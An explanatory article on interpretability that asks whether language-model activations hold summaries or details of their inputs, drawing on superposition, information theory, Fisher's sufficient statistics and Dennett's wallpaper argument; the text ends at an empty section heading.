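# Summary and Detailed Representations in Neural Network Activations

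## What an activation is and how researchers read one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To make the prediction, the network computes many lists of numbers, each called an activation. In the field of interpretability, researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Much of this work concerns how detailed the information in an activation is.

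Suppose a model has read a list of eighty animals, "shark, horse, owl, …", with a comma after each. At the last comma, the network has computed a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector might encode that the list contained a shark, a horse and an owl, and maybe their order. Or it might encode only that the items were animals, in which case replacing the owl with a wolf would have produced much the same vector. Researchers can call the vector in the second case a summary, since it encodes something about the group without identifying its members. There are many cases in between, such as "mostly sea animals" or "animals, and the last one was an owl".

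Anyone who reads a model's state for a practical purpose needs to know which case they are in. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English. If the model's input refers to a historical dynasty, the description may get the theme right but falsely claim that the text mentions a particular king of that dynasty. Someone who took the description literally would report that the model was thinking about that king.

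Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this tool in safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. An auditor running such a test wants to know whether the model has come up with a specific plan, and a state that holds only the general topic of plans is weak evidence of that. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic reports that its researchers read the descriptions for themes rather than single claims, and try to confirm their findings by other means.

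A poor description of an activation may be the fault of the tool that produced it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) distinguishes descriptions that lose information specific to the source from descriptions that add plausible details the activation does not support. One suspected cause of both is the describing model's own word associations. Given "animals, some from the sea", for example, it is likely to write "shark". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which tests lists of animals on Claude models, uses a tool that turns an activation into a readout of words the model is disposed to say. It similarly warns against treating a readout full of animal names as recall of the individual entries. Conversely, a tool that returns only "animals" may be too coarse to detect an owl that the activation does represent.

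### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before the network runs, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. "Shark" may be one token and the comma after it another, while the name of a rare animal might take three or four. Each token occupies a position in the sequence, and the model starts by looking up the token's vector, called its embedding.

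Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96.) A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and the other part, a small network that researchers call an MLP, works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the picture of this process that most later work uses. At every position there is one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. After three layers, then, the stream at a given position is simply

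embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + output of layer 3.

The stream does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there for every later layer, unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative.

The vector at the last comma changes from layer to layer. At the first layer, it encodes little more than the fact that this token is a comma. At the final layer, multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the model's prediction of the next token. The layers in between add any information about animals that the vector comes to hold.

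An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. A list of eighty animals, each followed by a comma, makes at least 160 tokens. A model with fifty layers computes a residual stream vector for each token at each layer, so the list produces at least 8,000 vectors. The question "Does the model remember the list?" is therefore too vague to test. A researcher has to specify which vector they mean, because an answer for the last comma at layer 30 does not necessarily hold for the token "shark" at layer 10.

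The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but Elhage and colleagues point out that many components share it. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a fifty-layer model, the neurons that have already added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. This shortage of space is one reason to suspect that networks often keep a summary where they could in principle have kept the detail.

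### How a comma comes to hold anything about animals

A comma is a useful position to examine because it has nothing to do with animals. Any information about animals in its vector must have come from other positions through attention, the only part of the network that can move information between positions.

Each layer contains a number of attention heads, which work in parallel. At the last comma, a head scores every position up to and including the comma for how well it matches what the head is looking for, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It also computes a vector from each of those positions, the "value", which is the material available for copying. Then it adds up the values according to their weights,

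result = A₁v₁ + A₂v₂ + A₃v₃ + …,

and adds a transformed version of the result to the comma's residual stream. Where a head copies from and what it copies are separate matters, as Elhage and colleagues stress. A head also handles only a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so what arrives at the comma is an extract of what was at the source.

The weights strongly affect how much detail the comma receives. If a head puts nearly all its weight on "owl", the comma receives information about an owl. If the head spreads its weight evenly over the eighty animals, the comma receives the average of their values. Averaging keeps what the values have in common at full strength but shrinks anything specific to the owl to one eightieth of its original size.

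In models of this kind, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vectors at "shark" contain nothing about the horse that follows. Earlier positions stay available as long as the text remains in the model's context. If a user then asks for the third animal, attention heads at the new positions can copy it directly from "owl", whatever the vectors at the last comma contain. Reciting the whole list correctly therefore doesn't show whether the vectors at the comma hold each animal or only a summary such as "animals".

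### Features as directions

There is little reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream, such as number 512, to represent a concept like "animal". One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model that behaves identically with completely different coordinates. This argument doesn't apply to single neurons inside the MLPs, but they often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

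Most researchers in the field work on the assumption that a feature, meaning a property the network represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation as the sum of the directions for the features that are present, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Researchers read one feature by taking the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products.

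A made-up stream with three dimensions is enough to see this work. Let the direction for "animal" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), for "tool" (0.8, −0.6, 0), and for "shark" (0, 0, 1). Each has length 1, and each is at right angles to the other two. Suppose the activation at the last comma is (3, 4, 0). The reading for "animal" is

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 5,

and the readings for "tool" and "shark" are both 0. Now suppose the activation had been (3, 4, 2). The "animal" reading is still 5, but "shark" now reads 2. The two states agree on the category, and only the second holds anything about a shark.

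### Superposition

Three dimensions have room for only three directions at right angles, and the example already uses all three. If the network also represents "horse", the new direction cannot be at right angles to all of the old ones. Suppose it is (0, 0.6, 0.8). A list that is about animals and contains a horse, with strengths 5 and 2, then gives the activation (3, 5.2, 1.6). Although the list contains no shark, its "shark" reading is 1.6, not far below the 2 that came from a real shark.

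Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for storing more features than there are dimensions, which causes this sort of interference. The interference is much weaker in high-dimensional spaces than in three dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues also trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were often present together, but kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon, when each was rarely present.

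This arrangement works when only a few features are active at a time, because there is little to interfere and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out small false readings. A list of eighty animals is an awkward case. Eighty separate animal directions active in one vector would be far from sparse, and different lists could add up to nearly the same activation.

The definition of a feature is not settled. Elhage and colleagues discuss several definitions without firmly committing to any. "Animal" and "shark" look like decent candidates, but "owl in third place" could be one feature or a combination of two. Some quantities also do not fit on a single straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how a Claude model tracks the number of characters in a line of text, and describes the count as a position along a curve that twists through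 several dimensions.

### Four kinds of tool

The directions were given in the three-dimensional example, but in a real model researchers have to find them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods for doing this into two broad approaches. A researcher can break the network into parts and then ask what each part does, or start from a concept and look for whatever in the network corresponds to it. With either approach, every available tool may miss a detail that is present in an activation, and a tool may also extract one that the network itself never uses.

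To build a probe, a researcher chooses a concept, such as whether a list contains an owl. The researcher collects activations at the last comma from thousands of different lists, labels each by whether its list contained an owl, and trains a small model to predict the label for lists it has not seen. In the simplest version, training finds a direction and a threshold, and the probe is the inner product from the earlier example. Sharkey and colleagues caution that a probe detects a correlation, which may not be a variable the network acts on.

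Reconstruction tries to recover the original input, or a description of it, from the activation, and checks how much information was preserved. The tool that invented the king uses this method. One network writes a text from the activation, a second rebuilds the activation from that text alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this goal doesn't require the text to be readable, or to have anything to do with what the activation represents.

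Sparse autoencoders need no list of concepts in advance, which *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) gives as their main contrast with probes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃, … and rewrites each activation h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where b is a fixed offset and nearly all the strengths f are zero. The dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues have up to 256 times as many directions as the layer under study has neurons. The directions come without names, so a person or another model has to look at the texts that activate each one and decide whether it means "animals", "sharks" or something nobody had thought of.

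In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation in the middle of a run and observes the effect on the output. Patching replaces all or part of an activation with values from a run on a different input, and *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes its use for tracing information to particular layers and positions. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. Ablation removes a direction by subtracting the direction multiplied by its reading. For example, removing "animal" from (3, 4, 2) leaves (0, 0, 2). If the model then continues the list with a hammer, the animal part of the vector probably affected the output.

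The word "probably" is needed because superposition also complicates ablation. The activation (3, 5.2, 1.6) comes from the list with a horse and no shark, but ablating "shark" from it lowers the "horse" reading from 4.4 to 3.12. If the model's output then changes, the cause isn't the loss of information about a shark.

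## What makes a representation a summary

A representation is a summary of a group if other groups would have produced the same representation,, meaning that the map from groups to representations is many-to-one. For example, the number of legs in a field is a summary of the animals there, because three horses, six owls, or one horse and four owls all have twelve legs. A record of only the number 12 leaves out whatever differs between these groups, such as the species and the number of animals.

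*Benefiting from Disorder* (Varshney and Goyal, 2007) mentions an anagram, ceiiinosssttuv, that Robert Hooke published in 1676 to establish that he was the first to find a law he had not yet announced. Two years later he published the sentence, *ut tensio sic vis*, "as is the extension, so is the force". The sorted letters preserve how often each letter occurs but not the order. Varshney and Goyal point out that an anagram is not enough for someone who wants the text, but it may be enough for someone who only wants to identify the language.

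Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, pictured each possible sample as a point in a space and used the term "isostatistical region" for a set of samples that a statistic merges by giving them all the same value. For an activation, the equivalent is the set of all lists that lead to the same vector at, say, the last comma at layer 30. Requiring identical vectors is a very strict test, because swapping the owl for a wolf will nearly always change some coordinate slightly, and proofs show that under certain assumptions it always will. Researchers therefore have to decide how close two vectors must be to count as the same, or which differences between them matter.

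### Eight animals, recorded four ways

Suppose a zoo's catalogue has 64 animals, which weigh 1 kg, 2 kg and so on up to 64 kg. They belong to 16 families of four animals each. Somebody writes down a list of eight animals, possibly with repeats. Identifying one animal out of 64 takes 6 bits, since 2⁶ = 64, so the ordered list takes 8 × 6 = 48 bits.

Without its order, the list becomes what mathematicians call a multiset, a collection in which an item can occur more than once but has no position. The standard counting formula, which Varshney and Goyal use, gives

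(71 choose 8) = 10,639,125,640

possible collections of eight animals, and telling that many apart takes 33.3 bits. Dropping the order has saved nearly 15 bits. Eight different animals can stand in 8! = 40,320 orders, which would be worth 15.3 bits, but lists with repeats have fewer orders, and eight owls have only one.

*Compressing Multisets with Large Alphabets using Bits-Back Coding* (2021) states the general relation:

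H(collection) = H(list) − H(list | collection).

Here H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify something, and the last term is the average number of bits needed to put the collection back in order. This term is large for long lists. Eighty animals from the same catalogue take 480 bits as a list but at most 138 as a collection. Varshney and Goyal prove that for a catalogue of fixed size, the number of bits needed for the collection grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

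The total weight and the most common family are two much smaller records. The total lies between 8 and 512 kg, so it has 505 possible values and takes just under 9 bits. The name of the family with the most entries on the list takes 4 bits, with ties going to whichever family comes first in the catalogue. The table shows which questions someone could generally answer from each record alone.

| Record | Bits | Which animal came third? | Was the owl on the list? | What was the average weight? | Which family was most common? |
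|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered list | 48 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Unordered collection | 33.3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Total weight | 9.0 | no | no | yes | no |
| Most common family | 4 | no | no | no | yes |

The total takes more than twice as many bits as the family name, but it doesn't identify the most common family. A bit count measures only a record's size. One record can replace another only if it distinguishes all the groups that the other distinguishes. The ordered list can replace the other three records, but the total and the family name can't replace each other.

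How much a summary leaves undetermined also depends on the group. A total of 8 kg can only come from eight entries of the lightest animal, so it determines the whole list. A total of 260 kg, the most common total, fits about two trillion ordered lists.

### Sufficient statistics

Fisher described the purpose of statistical methods as reducing data, which means replacing a mass of observations with a few quantities that hold as much of the relevant information as possible. Ideally, they hold all of it. A statistic is sufficient for estimating a quantity if no other statistic from the same sample would add information about that quantity.

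Take 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p. If the tosses are independent, the probability of any particular sequence with h heads is

pʰ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ʰ.

This formula does not depend on the order of the tosses, so two sequences with the same number of heads are equally probable whatever p is, and knowing which one occurred doesn't help estimate p. The number of heads is therefore as good as the full sequence for estimating p, although it takes fewer than 7 bits to record and the sequence takes 100.

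If a researcher suspects that the coin tends to repeat its last result, the order of the tosses matters, and the number of heads is no longer sufficient. Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the question and on assumptions about where the data came from. Fisher gives an example in which statisticians disagreed about the question. In tables of smallpox recoveries among vaccinated and unvaccinated patients, one school treated the proportion of patients who had been vaccinated as relevant, while others dismissed it.

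Two summaries of the same size can also lose different amounts of information. To estimate the spread of a normal distribution, one can average the distances of the observations from their mean, or average the squares of those distances. Both methods reduce the sample to a single number, but according to Fisher, someone who uses the first needs 14 per cent more observations to get an equally precise estimate.

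The same reasoning applies to the comma at the end of a list of animals. If a model only has to predict that another animal follows, the category may be sufficient. But if the list never repeats an animal, the category alone is not sufficient, because a good prediction also depends on which animals have already occurred.

Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, review cases in which a few numbers are enough to predict how well a neural network will perform as it learns. In the simplest case, a one-layer network with D weights, w, learns to imitate a "teacher" network with weights w*. If the inputs are random, the network's performance on new inputs depends only on

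Q = (w · w) / D and R = (w · w*) / D,

which measure how long the weight vector is and how far it extends in the teacher's direction. D could be a million, and two networks with the same Q and R would still perform equally well, even if their individual weights had little in common.

Q and R are sufficient for predicting performance, but they don't determine most other facts about the network. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues make this point about another popular summary, a table of how similar a layer's responses are for each pair of inputs. Rotating the layer's whole code can change how every neuron responds without changing the table. A practical way to find out what a summary omits is to look for changes that don't affect it.

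### The fewest bits for a tolerated error

Often there is no room for a sufficient statistic, and a summary has to give up some accuracy. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, worked out how much. One first chooses a distortion measure, which sets a cost for reproducing item i as item j. The function R(d) is then the smallest number of bits per item that keeps the average cost at or below d. In modern notation,

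R(d) = min I(X; Y), subject to an average distortion of at most d,

where X is the original item, Y is its reproduction, and the mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

Suppose every wrong animal costs the same, whichever animal it is. With 64 equally likely animals and a tolerated error rate d, the minimum works out at

R(d) = 6 − H(d) − d × log₂ 63,

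where H(d) is the entropy of an event with probability d. An error rate of zero requires the full 6 bits per animal. If one animal in ten may be wrong, about 4.9 bits are enough, and if half of them may be wrong, about 2. For eight animals that makes 48, 39.5 and 16 bits. These figures are lower limits, which codes approach by handling long blocks of items together, so a code for a single list of eight may need somewhat more.

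The distortion measure also determines which details are worth keeping. Suppose each animal gets 4 bits. If errors are measured in kilograms, a sensible code divides the catalogue into 16 bands of four neighbouring weights and records each animal's band, which gives its weight to within 2 kg. If mixing up two animals of the same family is harmless and every other error is serious, the code should record the family. Both codes take 32 bits for the list, but the weight code groups the owl with a rabbit that is a kilogram heavier, while the family code groups it with an eagle.

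*A compressed code for memory discrimination* (Zhou, Noh and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to people's memory for pictures. The example is a new yellow and green box of crayon chalk. After moderate compression, the memory is of a box of crayons. After severe compression, it is of a used, crumpled bag in yellow and red, which is about as specific as the original description but false. Anyone who turns a coarse code back into a picture or a sentence has to add details that the code lacks, and the result doesn't show which details came from the code. This may be how a description tool came to invent the king for a text about a dynasty.

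Further processing can't restore information that the code has lost. By the data processing inequality, if C depends on the source only through B, then C can't hold more information about the source than B does. In a transformer, this applies to all the positions of a layer taken together, but not to the last comma alone, because attention in a later layer may bring in information about the owl from other positions.

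### Analog and digital form

Bits measure how much information a signal carries, but not which facts it carries. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain what determines those facts in his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. *Sensation and Perception* (Dretske, 1981), an excerpt from the book, uses "analog" and "digital" in a slightly unusual sense. A signal carries the fact that s is F in digital form if it carries no more specific information about s. If it does carry more specific information, it carries the fact in analog form.

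In Dretske's example, the sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that fact in digital form because it leaves open how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like. A photograph carries the same fact in analog form because it can't show that there is coffee in the cup without also showing roughly how much. Every signal carries information in both forms. The most specific information it carries about its source is in digital form, and everything that follows from that information is in analog form.

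A signal can be digital in this sense and still be detailed. Dretske imagines a buzzer that goes off only when a scene exactly matches a certain photograph. The buzzer carries all the detail of the photograph in digital form. So a summary of a list must be a digital signal, and the most specific fact it carries about the list must leave open what the members are.

Dretske's main illustration is a speedometer connected to a device that sounds one of four tones to help new drivers change gear. The speedometer distinguishes 100 speeds, from 0 to 99 mph, which Dretske counts as 6.65 bits. The third tone sounds at any speed from 25 to 49 mph and carries 2 bits, though the four tones average about 1.7 bits across all speeds. The tone carries the fact that the speed is between 25 and 49 mph in digital form, while the pointer, which also shows the specific speed, carries it in analog form. Dretske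 argues that classification requires this loss of detail, because a system has not treated 32 and 43 mph as the same kind of thing until some part of it discards the difference. He thinks seeing and believing are related in the same way. Someone who glances at a playground may see all 27 children but believe only that there are many.

Applying the distinction to an activation requires knowing when a signal carries a fact. Dretske (1983) argues in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* that a signal carries the fact that s is F only if the probability that s is F is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. One of his reasons for requiring certainty is that a lower threshold, such as 90 per cent, would allow a signal to carry each of two facts without carrying both together.

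This standard is demanding for neural networks. A vector that raises the probability of an owl from 10 to 95 per cent does not carry the fact that there was an owl, although it carries some information about the owl by Shannon's measure. What a vector carries also depends on what the receiver already knows. If the owl is the only bird that appears in a researcher's test lists, a vector that encodes just "there was a bird" also carries the fact that there was an owl.

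### Information carried and information used

In the three-dimensional example, the activation (3, 4, 2) had an "animal" reading of 5 and a "shark" reading of 2. If the shark reading is reliable, the vector carries the information that the list contained a shark. In Dretske's terms, it then carries the category in analog form, which makes it a detailed representation in terms of the information it carries. But if every later step of the network uses only the "animal" direction, the model would produce the same output from (3, 4, 0), which comes from a list of animals without a shark. In that case, (3, 4, 2) is a summary in terms of the information the model uses.

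The two verdicts are compatible because one is about the map from lists to vectors and the other is about the map from lists to the effects of those vectors. Two lists can have different vectors with the same effects, just as two speeds can give different pointer readings but the same tone. An auditor who wants to know what anyone could extract from a model's state needs the first map, but the second matters more for predicting the model's behaviour from that state.

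Dretske's own definition of analog and digital form concerns only the information a signal carries, but for his theory of knowledge he also has to explain how information can cause something. According to Dretske, information causes an effect only when the properties of the signal that carry the information cause that effect. In his example, two friends have agreed on a signal of three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. The knocks carry the information that the friend has arrived, and they also frighten away a fly. Any knocks of the same loudness would have frightened the fly, so the information didn't cause it to leave. In the activation (3, 4, 2), the third coordinate carries the information about the shark, so ablating the "shark" direction tests whether the model uses that coordinate.

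### What a summary is easily confused with

A compact representation can be fully detailed. A file compressor such as ZIP shortens files without giving two different files the same compressed form, so the original can be recovered exactly. Similarly, "eight owls" is far shorter than most lists of eight animals, but it specifies every animal on the list.

Uncertainty is harder to distinguish from a summary, since both leave open what the individual members are. Someone who misheard one entry may think it was either an owl or a wolf, and hearing it again would resolve the uncertainty. By contrast, someone who remembers only that the total weight was 260 kg may be certain of that total. Representing uncertainty can also take more space than representing the answer. A full set of probabilities for one entry has 64 numbers that add up to 1, while identifying the animal takes only 6 bits.

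A summary can be precise or vague. A total weight of 260 kg is precise, whereas "heavy animals" is vague because no exact weight separates heavy animals from the rest.

Abstraction is also many-to-one, since calling an owl a bird merges it with other birds. But abstraction can be applied to each item separately. Replacing each of the eight animals with its family gives a list of eight family names, which takes 32 bits and still keeps the number of entries and their order. Getting the 4-bit summary of the group requires a further step, such as keeping only the most common family.

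Finally, sparseness concerns how many units are active at a time. A network with a separate unit for every possible list could identify any list completely with one active unit, so its code would be as sparse as possible and lose nothing. An average loses detail but can still have a nonzero value in every coordinate. Zhou and colleagues treat sparseness and lossy compression as competing explanations of how the brain keeps similar memories apart. When they added sparseness constraints to networks that compress and reconstruct images, the networks needed more information and made larger errors.

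### Kinds of summary

Changing any one member of a group changes the average a little. If a wolf replaces an owl that weighs 30 kg less, the average weight of the eight animals rises by 3.75 kg. The average may not match any member's weight. For example, four animals of 1 kg and four of 64 kg average 32.5 kg. The average also doesn't determine the size of the group, since listing every animal twice gives the same average. A count gives the size of the group but doesn't depend on which animals are in it.

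Researchers can test whether a representation of a list is a category label or an average by replacing the list's members one at a time. An average changes gradually as members are replaced. The label for a list of eight birds stays the same however many birds are swapped for other birds, but a single wolf may be enough to change it.

One kind of summary represents a whole group by a typical example. A list of birds might produce a vector close to the one for "robin", whether or not the list contained a robin. This kind is particularly easy to mistake for detail, because a tool that reads "robin" from the vector gives the same result whether the robin is a typical example or a remembered entry. Testing lists of typical birds that don't include a robin would help to distinguish the two.

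A rule with exceptions, such as "animals, and the last one was an owl", is detailed about a few members and coarse about the rest. Suppose that seven of the eight entries come from one family and the other does not. Naming the family takes 4 bits, giving the position of the exception takes 3, and identifying the exceptional animal among the 60 outside the family takes about 5.9. These roughly 13 bits specify one entry completely and leave 4⁷ = 16,384 possible lists. Each further exception specifies another entry, until the rule and its exceptions give the full list. A rule such as "the first eight animals in the catalogue, in order" is not a summary, because it specifies every entry without any exceptions.

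## Representing many things without representing each: Dennett's wallpaper and the speckled hen

People often seem to see every member of a large group at once, even when they could not have looked closely at most of them. Philosophers have used such cases to ask whether a mind can represent that there are many things of some kind without representing each one. The same question arises for a vector that a model computes after reading the names of eighty animals.

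The best-known case comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book *Consciousness Explained* (1991). A visitor enters a room whose wallpaper repeats one portrait of Marilyn Monroe hundreds of times, and almost immediately seems to see hundreds of identical Marilyns. But *"Filling in" for Presentation* (2004), a blog post that quotes the passage, points out that the visitor can look directly at only one or two portraits in that time. Only the fovea, the small central part of the retina, has the resolution needed to recognise the face. Further out, the visitor can't tell a portrait from a blob of the same shape, yet doesn't seem to see a couple of Marilyns surrounded by blobs.

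Dennett (1992), in *Filling in Versus Finding Out*, explains the experience without supposing that the brain copies the clear portrait across the rest of the wall. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The brain has examined one or two portraits, has received no evidence that the others differ, and has concluded that the rest are the same.
2. Once it has reached this conclusion, no later process needs copies of the portrait.
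3. The brain doesn't make representations that no later process needs.
4. So the brain represents that there are hundreds of Marilyns, without representing each of them.

The conclusion in step 1 only requires that some process in the visual system determines what is on the wall and that other processes can act on the result. It doesn't have to be a conscious thought.

Step 4 is hard to accept because the wall looks so detailed. Dennett replies that we can't infer the form of a representation from what it represents. The sentence "The moon goes round the earth" represents continuous motion, but nothing in the sentence moves. Dennett (1996) gives a similar example in *Seeing is Believing*. If someone cuts a film into frames and jumbles them, numbering the frames is enough to record their order, without splicing them back together. A vector could likewise represent the order of a list without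 having parts arranged in that order. The philosopher Alex Byrne, in a commentary on Pessoa, Thompson and Noë's *Finding out about filling-in* (1998), describes the mistaken inference as confusing a representation of detail with a detailed representation.

Introspection can't show that a representation lacks detail, either. People who imagine a shape rotating report that it turns continuously, and Dennett notes that later timing experiments partly confirmed this.

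If the portraits are identical, "hundreds of Marilyns" leaves out very little. Like "eight owls" in the zoo example, it specifies what every member is. The visitor's representation is still a summary, because other walls would have produced it too. If a portrait near the edge of view had a moustache, the visitor's brain would probably have formed the same representation. Dennett suggests experiments that vary the pattern to measure how large a difference must be before people notice it. He compares them to the children's puzzle of finding the two identical clowns in a row of very similar ones, which people usually solve slowly.

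### Bellotto's crowd

Another of Dennett's examples is closer to a list of animals, because the people in it all seem different. At a museum in North Carolina, Dennett saw a view of Dresden by the eighteenth-century painter Bernardo Bellotto. He admired the tiny figures crossing a distant bridge, in their various costumes and postures, and thought Bellotto must have painted them with a magnifying glass. When he leaned in, he found only blobs and dabs of paint, with no hands, hats or shoulders.

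Dennett's brain represented the dabs of paint as people. He doubts that it also produced representations of particular hands or hats, although he grants that only experiments could settle this. He thinks the content was something like "a variety of people in various costumes", without specifying what any one person wore.

The visitor who reports hundreds of Marilyns on the wallpaper is right, and could check by walking along the wall. But the costumes on the bridge in the painting never existed, so looking longer couldn't have revealed them. If someone had asked Dennett to describe one of the figures before he leaned in, he might have described a plausible costume that was made up, like the king in the text about a dynasty.

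### Objections to the argument

Dennett's wallpaper of identical portraits is a thought experiment. His claim that the brain concludes that the other portraits are the same relies mainly on the known limits of vision outside the fovea. A reader who commented on *"Filling in" for Presentation* thinks people see a few clear portraits and many fuzzy ones, and only later remember having seen hundreds. If so, the brain draws the conclusion when it remembers the wallpaper, and perception is patchier than Dennett assumes.

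Francisco Varela and Pierre Vermersch, who also commented on Pessoa and colleagues, object that Dennett leaves out what the visitor is trying to do. Someone checking that the portraits are identical will look at the wall differently from a bored patient in a dentist's waiting room. Another commentator, the neuroscientist Peter De Weerd, gives an example that supports Dennett. A reader seems to see a whole page of English words, but wouldn't immediately notice if a paragraph ended in another language.

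"The same" could also mean several things. Dennett describes an experiment by the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran using the blind spot, the area without light receptors where the optic nerve leaves the retina. People looked at a field of yellow rings, with the blind spot covering the inner edge of one of them. They saw that ring as a solid yellow disc, which stood out from the others. The brain had extended the colour next to the gap; generalising from the group would have produced another ring. A summary based on a few nearby samples can therefore be wrong about a group even when evidence about the rest of the group is available.

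The claim that no later process needs the copies is most plausible if they would only serve to show the scene to an observer inside the head. There is no such observer, but other processes could use a spread-out representation. Pessoa and colleagues describe a row of grey patches, each brighter than the last by the same ratio. Early visual cells respond mainly to contrast at edges, so they respond the same way at both ends of the row. To tell how light a patch is, the brain has to combine responses from the whole row, and it could do so by filling-in, which spreads signals inwards from the edges. An animal that flees from light grey objects could then act on the signal at a single location. Pessoa and colleagues acknowledge that the brain could combine the responses in other ways, so the example gives filling-in a use but doesn't prove that it happens.

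The principle that the brain makes only what it needs is a guess about efficiency. The psychologist Richard Gregory, another commentator, asks why a brain that already has a complicated mechanism for completing surfaces wouldn't use it. Such a mechanism might keep running even when its results are useless. The principle is also unreliable for transformers, since information can stay in the residual stream without any later layer using it.

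### Evidence that signals spread across gaps

Pessoa and colleagues agree with Dennett that seeing a continuous surface doesn't require a continuous representation in the brain. But they review experiments suggesting that the brain sometimes produces one anyway.

In one of these, by Paradiso and Nakayama, people saw a bright disc for 16 milliseconds and then, after a short delay, a pattern of thin lines. If brightness spreads inwards from the edge of the disc, the lines should be able to interrupt it. When the lines appeared 50 to 100 milliseconds after the disc, its centre looked much darker. After longer delays they had little effect. The most effective delay was also longer for lines farther from the edge. The results fit a signal that travels at 110 to 150 degrees of visual angle per second, which would take 33 to 46 milliseconds to cross five degrees. If the brain just labelled the whole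 disc "bright", there would be no obvious reason for the delay to depend on distance.

Recordings from single cells support the same conclusion. De Weerd and colleagues showed people a texture with a hole in it. After several seconds of steady gaze, the hole seemed to fill with texture, and larger holes took longer. They then showed the patterns to monkeys and recorded from cells that respond to the part of the scene where the hole was. At first these cells fired less than they did for an unbroken texture, but their firing rose to a similar level over about the time people needed to see the hole fill.

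Some results count against spreading. Dennett cites an experiment in which Ramachandran made a square fade into a yellow background and then introduced a thin black ring inside the square. The yellow filled the inside of the ring too, although a spreading signal should have stopped at the ring. Ramachandran concluded that the visual system assigns a colour to the region as a whole. This conclusion depends on when the ring appeared, because a ring can't block a signal that has already passed. In Paradiso and Nakayama's experiment, lines that appeared late also made little difference.

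In his reply to Pessoa and colleagues, Dennett concedes that he had been ignorant of much of this work and had made some errors as a result. But he denies that slow effects can explain ordinary seeing. The eye rarely stays still for more than about 200 milliseconds, so a hole that takes seconds to fill would not have time to fill during normal vision. De Weerd answers that most of those seconds pass while the brain's response to the hole's boundary weakens, and that the texture then spreads quickly to fill the hole.

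The evidence is fairly strong that the brain spreads signals for brightness and for some illusory edges, which is enough to refute the claim that it always just draws conclusions. But none of these experiments shows the brain copying anything as complex as a face, and Pessoa and colleagues accept that the brain doesn't represent hundreds of separate Marilyns. They even suspect that in some experiments with simpler textures, the visual system merely signals that there is more of the same. The evidence therefore doesn't overturn Dennett's conclusion about the wallpaper, though his principle of thrift can't establish it alone.

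### What is illusory about the wallpaper

Pessoa and colleagues also think Dennett wrongly implies that the visitor doesn't really see all the Marilyns, because the brain has no detailed representation of them. In their view, seeing is something a whole animal does in its surroundings, and you can't work out what it sees just by listing its brain states. They say the visitor is conscious of hundreds of Marilyns because they are on the wall and the visitor sees them.

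Van Gulick (1998), in *Analytical isomorphism and Marilyn Monroe*, thinks they have misread Dennett. He argues that Dennett regards the beliefs people naively form about their experience of the wall as illusory, not the experience itself. Dennett's target is the theory that conscious experience has a special medium, continuous and specific at every point. If nothing in the brain holds enough detail to support such a medium, the theory fails, even though the visitor is right about the wall. Van Gulick believes that experience does have a distinctive way of presenting things, so he takes the example as a challenge to explain how an experience of that kind could have gaps.

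In his reply to Pessoa and colleagues, Dennett endorses much the same reading. He agrees that the visitor sees a room papered with identical Marilyns. He calls the illusion a theorist's illusion, but adds that ordinary people are theorists too. They assume that a detailed experience requires an equally detailed representation, and are astonished to learn otherwise.

Van Gulick also asks what the brain must represent for someone to experience a fully detailed wall, a question that does not depend on how we read Dennett. Pessoa and colleagues answer that the brain need not represent all the detail, but that answer leaves open what it does represent.

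### Ignoring a gap and representing more

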